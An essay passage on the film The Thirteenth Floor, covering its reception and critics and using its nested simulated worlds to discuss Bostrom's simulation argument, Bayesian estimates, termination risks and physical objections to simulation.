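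The film cost an estimated $16 million and took $4.3 million in its first American weekend, according to IMDb. It grossed $11.8 million in the US, according to Rotten Tomatoes, and about $18.5 million worldwide. Since cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, the film almost certainly didn't recover its costs at the box office.

Rotten Tomatoes counts 63 reviews of *The Thirteenth Floor*, of which 29 per cent are favourable. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, gives the film 36 out of 100. Audiences polled by CinemaScore graded it D+. At the Saturn Awards, *The Matrix* beat it to the prize for best science fiction film.

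Bad timing explains some of the film's poor reception. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* says it more or less failed on release, two months after *The Matrix*, but also blames the retro look, the lack of action and Rusnak's stiff direction of his American cast. Rosenbaum gave it one star. He was hopeful for the first half hour, but the flat characters and borrowed images disappointed him. Hall's apartment reminded him of *Blade Runner*, the nightclub of *The Shining*, and Natasha of Kim Novak's second role in *Vertigo*. He admitted that he might have been more receptive without the three other films, though he thought the characters would have put him off anyway. He accused *The Matrix* of the same worship of digital technology.

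Booker was writing twenty years later, so he cannot have felt the same fatigue, but his verdict is nearly as harsh. He thinks *The Thirteenth Floor* is probably the least accomplished of the three simulation films released in America that spring, and he feels sorry for the actors who have to speak its dialogue. He finds the plot twists clumsy and complains that a cynical film noir turns into a sentimental love story. He does admire the almost colourless 1937 scenes, but jokes that praising only a film's visuals is like praising only the language of *Hamlet*. He also suggests that false emotion may suit a story in which it is so hard to tell what is authentic, though the same defence would excuse any badly written film about simulations.

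### The case for the film

Žižek is the film's most famous defender, but it is hard to establish what he said. *Looking Back on the Horrors* reports that he publicly defended the film and thought it better than *The Matrix* at exploring the consequences of the simulation hypothesis, but gives no quotation or source. In a shorter version that circulates, he calls the film "much better than The Matrix", but those words aren't in the article. The difference matters because in the longer version he praises the film only for how it handles an idea, which would at least fit his 1999 guess about a second matrix.

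In a 2024 essay for the film's 25th anniversary, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Rizwan Virk argued that *The Thirteenth Floor* "may be a better and richer representation" of several aspects of the simulation hypothesis than *The Matrix*. Virk teaches a college course on simulation theory, and his students still watch *The Matrix* first. In *Is reality just a simulation?* (2025), he puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about 70 per cent, so he has reason to value a film for how well it illustrates the idea.

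Willis offers similar praise. The abstract of *Hey! What Did You Do To the World?* calls *The Thirteenth Floor* "much more radical" in how it treats the Real, a term from psychoanalysis for whatever escapes our words and images. Jean Baudrillard, the French theorist whose book appears early in *The Matrix*, complained that the Wachowskis confused his ideas about simulation with Plato's contrast between illusion and reality. Rusnak's film is less open to that complaint, because the world outside Hall's simulation may be another simulation.

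Dowd admires the bleak idea but thinks the film is slow and little more than a predictable twist. Bloody Disgusting's reassessment is the most favorable about the film's quality, though it doesn't call it an unsung masterpiece. It praises the noir atmosphere and the cast, particularly Mol and D'Onofrio, and attributes the film's poor reputation partly to its release date.

The film's defenders are right about its ideas, at least about simulated people. *The Thirteenth Floor* makes a simulated person its hero, while *The Matrix* hardly considers such people. This doesn't rebut Booker or Rosenbaum, who mostly complained about dialogue, tone and character. Those faults also weaken the film's treatment of its best idea, because flat characters make it harder to convince the audience that the people of 1937 are real.

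## The film's nested worlds and the simulation argument

Hall finds out that he is simulated by driving into the desert. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people could have reason to suspect it without leaving home, just by estimating how many simulated people there are. He made the case in "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?", which *The Philosophical Quarterly* published in 2003, four years after the film came out. In his terms, a posthuman civilization is one with enough computing power to simulate huge numbers of conscious people, and an ancestor-simulation is a simulation of its makers' own past, with conscious people in it. Bostrom argues that at least one of these claims is true:

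1. Almost every civilization at our stage dies out before it becomes posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs a significant number of ancestor-simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The third claim is the simulation hypothesis, but Bostrom leaves open which of the three is true. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a number. He has noticed that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which claim is true, but disagree about which one it is.

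The 2003 paper contains a formula for the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated:

fₛᵢₘ = (fₚ × fᵢ × N) ÷ (fₚ × fᵢ × N + 1)

- fₛᵢₘ is the fraction of people who are simulated.
- fₚ is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to become posthuman.
- fᵢ is the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor-simulations, or have members who want to and can afford it.
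- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of those interested civilizations runs.

Suppose that one civilization in 100 becomes posthuman (fₚ), one in 100 of those is interested in running simulations (fᵢ), and each interested one runs a million (N). Multiplying the three gives the average number of simulated histories for every unsimulated one, in this case 100. Then 100 of every 101 histories are simulated, and so are about 99 per cent of people. Bostrom thinks N would be astronomically large, so the fraction of people who are simulated can stay small only if fₚ or fᵢ is very close to zero.

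Getting from this fraction to your own chances requires what Bostrom calls a bland principle of indifference. If 99 per cent of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no other evidence, you should be 99 per cent confident that you are too. According to Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts everything in the argument except this step. Bostrom defends the principle by arguing that if everyone guessed that they belonged to the unsimulated minority, almost all of them would be wrong.

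The simulation argument concerns pure sims. Bostrom (2003) writes in *The Simulation Argument*, an article for the Times Higher Education Supplement, that if his readers are in a simulation, their brains are part of it. This affects how many simulated people there could be. If minds can run on computers at all, a computer could run any number of them, whereas every biosim needs a living brain, and Chalmers points out in the Nautilus extract that the supply of brains is limited. Connecting people to the Matrix moves them into a simulation without creating more people. The philosopher Barry Dainton has tried to extend the argument to cover the possibility that computers can't be conscious, but Bostrom's version requires simulated minds.

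In his article, Bostrom calls the plot of *The Matrix* "ridiculous" because its machines keep human brains in tanks just to produce power. But the article's subtitle still refers to a high probability of "Living in a Matrix", and his FAQ opens with a still from the film. *The Thirteenth Floor* would have suited his argument better, because its people are pure sims living in a version of their makers' recent past.

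### Counting the worlds

Jane tells Hall that his world is one of thousands and the only one to have built a simulation of its own. If one base reality runs 1,000 simulated worlds, and one of those runs the 1937 simulation, there are 1,002 worlds, of which 1,001 are simulated. If every world also has the same population, 1,001 of every 1,002 people are simulated.

| What people know about their world | Worlds that fit | Simulated worlds among them | Chance of being simulated |
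|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is one of the 1,002 | 1,002 | 1,001 | 99.9% |
| It has not built a simulation | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| It has built a simulation | 2 | 1 | 50% |

Someone who knew how the film's worlds are nested could estimate their own chance of being simulated. Base reality contains simulations, so anyone whose world doesn't contain one must be simulated. Ashton, in 1937, could therefore be certain that he is simulated. Hall could be in either of the two worlds that contain a simulation, so his chance of being simulated is one in two. Building a simulation would thus raise a person's chance of being in base reality. If the last shot means that 2024 is being simulated from another world, three worlds contain simulations and two of those are simulated, which raises Hall's chance of being simulated to two in three.

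Equal populations are a large assumption, because Hall's makers simulated only Southern California. If base reality has 8 billion people and each simulated world has 20 million, the share of people who are simulated falls to about 71 per cent, and to only about one in 400 among people whose world has built a simulation. But Bostrom's principle compares people with similar experiences, and he says it is less clear whether it applies when their experiences are very different. If Hall compares himself only with other Southern Californians, his odds of being simulated are even again.

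### What Hall should make of his success

When Hall inherits the company, he knows only that his colleagues have built a simulation. In the 2003 article, Bostrom says that if we were about to switch on our own simulations, we could conclude with great confidence that we were in one. Our success would be strong evidence that civilizations survive long enough to build simulations and want to build them, which would leave only the simulation hypothesis.

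Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, works this out with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Kipping, an astronomer, compares two hypotheses: that nobody ever builds simulations containing conscious people, and that somebody does. He starts by giving each a probability of one half. If nobody builds them, we are certainly in base reality. If somebody does, and there are S simulated worlds, our chance of being in base reality is 1 in S + 1. The overall chance that we are in base reality is therefore

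½ + ½ × 1/(S + 1)

With the film's 1,001 simulated worlds, this calculation gives a 50.05 per cent chance of living in base reality. The chance of being simulated stays below half, however many simulations there are. Kipping objects that Elon Musk's estimate of billion-to-one odds against our living in base reality leaves out the possibility that nobody builds simulations.

Kipping's limit of a half comes from his starting odds. Someone who began 90 per cent confident that simulators exist would end up about 90 per cent confident of being simulated. Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among his three claims, which puts the chance that we are simulated at about a third.

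Kipping's method is more useful for showing how Hall's estimate should change. Once Hall's company has built its simulation, he can rule out the hypothesis that nobody builds them, which was the main reason to think he was in base reality. His chance of being in base reality is now one divided by the number of worlds that have built simulations. If he considered only Jane's structure, his chance of being simulated would rise only slightly, from 49.95 to 50 per cent.

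But Hall has no reason to think that only two worlds have built simulations. People in a simulation of their makers' past may well go on to build simulations themselves. Suppose that base reality runs 1,000 worlds, that one in 100 of these runs 1,000 more, and that one in 100 of those also runs 1,000. Then 111 worlds have built simulations, and Hall's chance of being in base reality is less than 1 per cent. If he thinks structures like this one are reasonably likely, his success in building a simulation is strong evidence that he is simulated.

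Kipping also discusses a difficulty that the physicist Sean Carroll raised. If computing power runs short further down, most simulated worlds are at the bottom, where nobody can simulate conscious people. The simulation argument then suggests that we probably live in a world where such simulations are impossible, even though it assumes they are possible. Kipping replies that people at the bottom could still make simulations good enough to persuade them that conscious ones are possible. Hall therefore should ask whether Ashton is conscious or only a good imitation, at least until Ashton wakes up in the laboratory.

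### The plan to shut down 1937

The 1937 simulation seems to run on a computer in Hall's laboratory, but that computer is simulated too, so machines in 2024 must do all the computing. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, consider chains of simulations in which each computer obeys the same physical laws as the world it simulates and is smaller than that world. They argue that the computing resources eventually run out and every simulation further down stops, unless an outside programmer intervenes.

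Bostrom suggests in his FAQ that such a programmer could stop a simulated civilization from using too much computing power, or end it soon after it started to. Most civilizations would then be "leaf nodes", simulated worlds that never run simulations of their own. In the worked example, 1,000 of the 1,001 simulated worlds are already leaf nodes. If Jane closed the 1937 simulation, Hall's world would become one too. Saving computing power would be a sensible reason for her to care what happens on a simulated thirteenth floor.

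The philosopher Preston Greene warns that a rule against nested simulations could endanger the people who make it. As *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (Turchin, Batin and colleagues, 2019) summarises his argument, someone who simulates her own past and commits to ending the simulation if it ever contains another has in effect sentenced herself to death, because she is probably in such a simulation already. Jane's plan is milder, because she wants to close 1937 and spare the world that built it. If 2024 is simulated and its makers follow her example, they will close Hall's world and leave hers running, whereas under the rule Greene describes they would end hers.

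Greene concludes that we shouldn't create ancestor-simulations. A later paper, *The simulation argument reconsidered*, infers that advanced civilizations will see the danger and abstain, which would make Bostrom's second claim true. Bostrom replies on his website that the claim would hold only if almost everybody abstained. Most people would still be simulated if a few civilizations cared more about simulations than about their own safety, or if a few individuals acted against their civilization's interests. Fuller illustrates the point, since he built his city without knowing that anyone above him might object.

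### The edge of the world as a test

Hall's drive to the wireframe gives him unusually clear evidence that his world is simulated, but only because that world is badly made. Chalmers argues that a local simulation has to be flexible. People talk to others far away, watch foreign news and travel, so the simulators must keep adding detail. For example, they would have to revise the far side of the Moon once a spacecraft could photograph it.

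Bostrom points out that some computer games create new landscape wherever the player goes. The people of 2024 could have created Nevada as Hall drove towards it. If he had still noticed something wrong, Bostrom's simulators could have edited his memory or restarted the world from a saved copy. The film's simulators instead put up a sign saying that the road was closed, but they plainly lack the superintelligence that Bostrom assumes simulators have.

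For the same reason, he distrusts reports of glitches in our own world. Even if we are simulated, he thinks hallucination, faulty memory or fraud is a more likely explanation. Hall, a murder suspect with a gap in his memory, would make a poor witness. His sighting is still better evidence than most, because Fuller's letter told him what to try before he set out, and Ashton had already discovered the truth about 1937 in the same way.

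Scientists have looked for subtler signs that our world is simulated. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible evidence for other civilizations, lists the limits of a computational grid, rounding errors in physical laws, and quantum effects caused by saving computing power. In 2014, Silas Beane and colleagues proposed looking for a grid in the arrival directions of the most energetic cosmic rays. Bostrom doubts that simulators would use a uniform grid across the whole universe, because it would be wasteful.

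Turchin and colleagues describe another test, which used the errors that radiation causes in computer memory. If the radiation were striking the simulators' hardware, moving one of our computers underground should not change its error rate. The errors became much rarer in a shielded bunker, so they come from our own world. This result counts only against simulations in which faults in the simulators' hardware would appear.

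Greene thinks such tests are dangerous. Simulators who want to learn how unsimulated civilizations develop have less use for a simulation whose inhabitants have discovered they are simulated, and they might switch it off. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a decisive test if we find one. Philosophical arguments don't carry this risk, because unsimulated people would come up with them too.

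By this standard, Fuller's letter is reckless. Hall's world survives the experiment, perhaps because David can enjoy himself there whether or not Hall knows the truth. Greene's warning fits Galouye's novel better, because its operators depend on their simulation for survey data.

Bostrom describes evidence that would show you are in a simulation. A window might appear with a message telling you so, or the simulators might bring you into their own world, as happens to Hall. Chalmers would probably be convinced by very strong evidence, but he says even that would fall short of proof, since you might be hallucinating or living in an unsimulated world where wizards are deceiving you.

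### The cost of simulating a world

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Vazza uses the physical link between information and energy to estimate the energy and power needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at a low resolution that still agrees with observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, the requirement is either incompatible with physics or astronomically large. He concludes that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate it, whatever technology its inhabitants had, though a universe with very different physics might.

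Bostrom replies that Vazza misses the point by assuming a full simulation. The simulators need only make the world look real to the people inside, and can fill in the details when somebody looks. Even if full simulations were possible, there would be more partial ones, because the same computer could run far more of them. Edge and Brown (2026), in a commentary on *Astrophysical constraints*, respond similarly. In a post about the commentary, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they praise Vazza's calculations but say that he doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise.

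Bostrom's reply works against Vazza's estimate for the whole universe. It is less fair as a criticism of the estimate for a low-resolution Earth, which is already a shortcut. In that case, they disagree about neutrinos. Vazza requires the simulation to be fine enough to account for them, while Bostrom thinks the simulators could just alter the instrument readings.

Neukart and colleagues report an objection from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who asks what program could leave out small-scale detail without anybody noticing an inconsistency. Small-scale processes affect large-scale ones, as they do in the weather, so simulators can't just ignore them. Bostrom relies on superintelligent AI to invent the missing details and repair any mistakes. That may be possible, but he doesn't say how it would work. Vazza has shown that simulating our physics in full would take a prohibitive amount of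 resources, but nobody has shown how much less a simulation that leaves out details would need.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes further and calls the simulation hypothesis logically impossible. It argues that a complete and consistent theory of the universe must include truths that no algorithm can establish, so no computer could reproduce the universe's full structure. This argument has the same weakness as Vazza's estimate for the whole universe, since Bostrom's simulators don't need to reproduce that structure, just as the makers of Hall's world left out Nevada.

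### The question of influence

*The Thirteenth Floor* came out before Bostrom's paper, but there is no good evidence that it influenced him. In December 2001, Bostrom told a mailing list that he had just finished the paper and that an earlier version had leaked (Bostrom, 2001, *New website*).

In his FAQ on the simulation argument, Nick Bostrom explains how he arrived at it. He had written his doctorate on probability and on how people should reason about their own place in the world, and had separately been thinking about future technology. For a couple of years he tried out a rough version on colleagues during coffee breaks at conferences, and they would say it was interesting and change the subject. Then, while lecturing at Yale, he realised on his way to the gym that he could make the argument rigorous, and he had worked out its essential structure by the end of his workout.

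He doesn't mention any film or novel in this account. His website does list *The Thirteenth Floor*, *The Matrix* and *Welt am Draht* among fictional treatments of simulation, and a note adds Galouye's novel. So he learned of these works at some point, but the list doesn't show when, or that they influenced him.

The biologist Richard Dawkins connects Galouye's novel with Bostrom in his essay *Are our heads in the cloud?*, but doesn't say that Bostrom had read it. Dawkins admires the novel. He says that *The Matrix*, which he calls silly, revived its idea, and that serious philosophers such as Bostrom have taken the idea up. He expects that humans will become able to simulate their past and will want to, and concludes that we could very probably be simulated ourselves.

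Dawkins then adds his own speculation about how something as small as a human brain can do so much. A phone seems to hold an encyclopedia because it is connected to servers elsewhere, and he wonders whether our brains, if we are simulated, might also draw on computing power outside our skulls. Something like this is true of Hall, whose thinking all takes place on a computer in 2024. Dawkins doesn't mention *The Thirteenth Floor*, although it is the 1999 film that actually adapted Galouye's novel.
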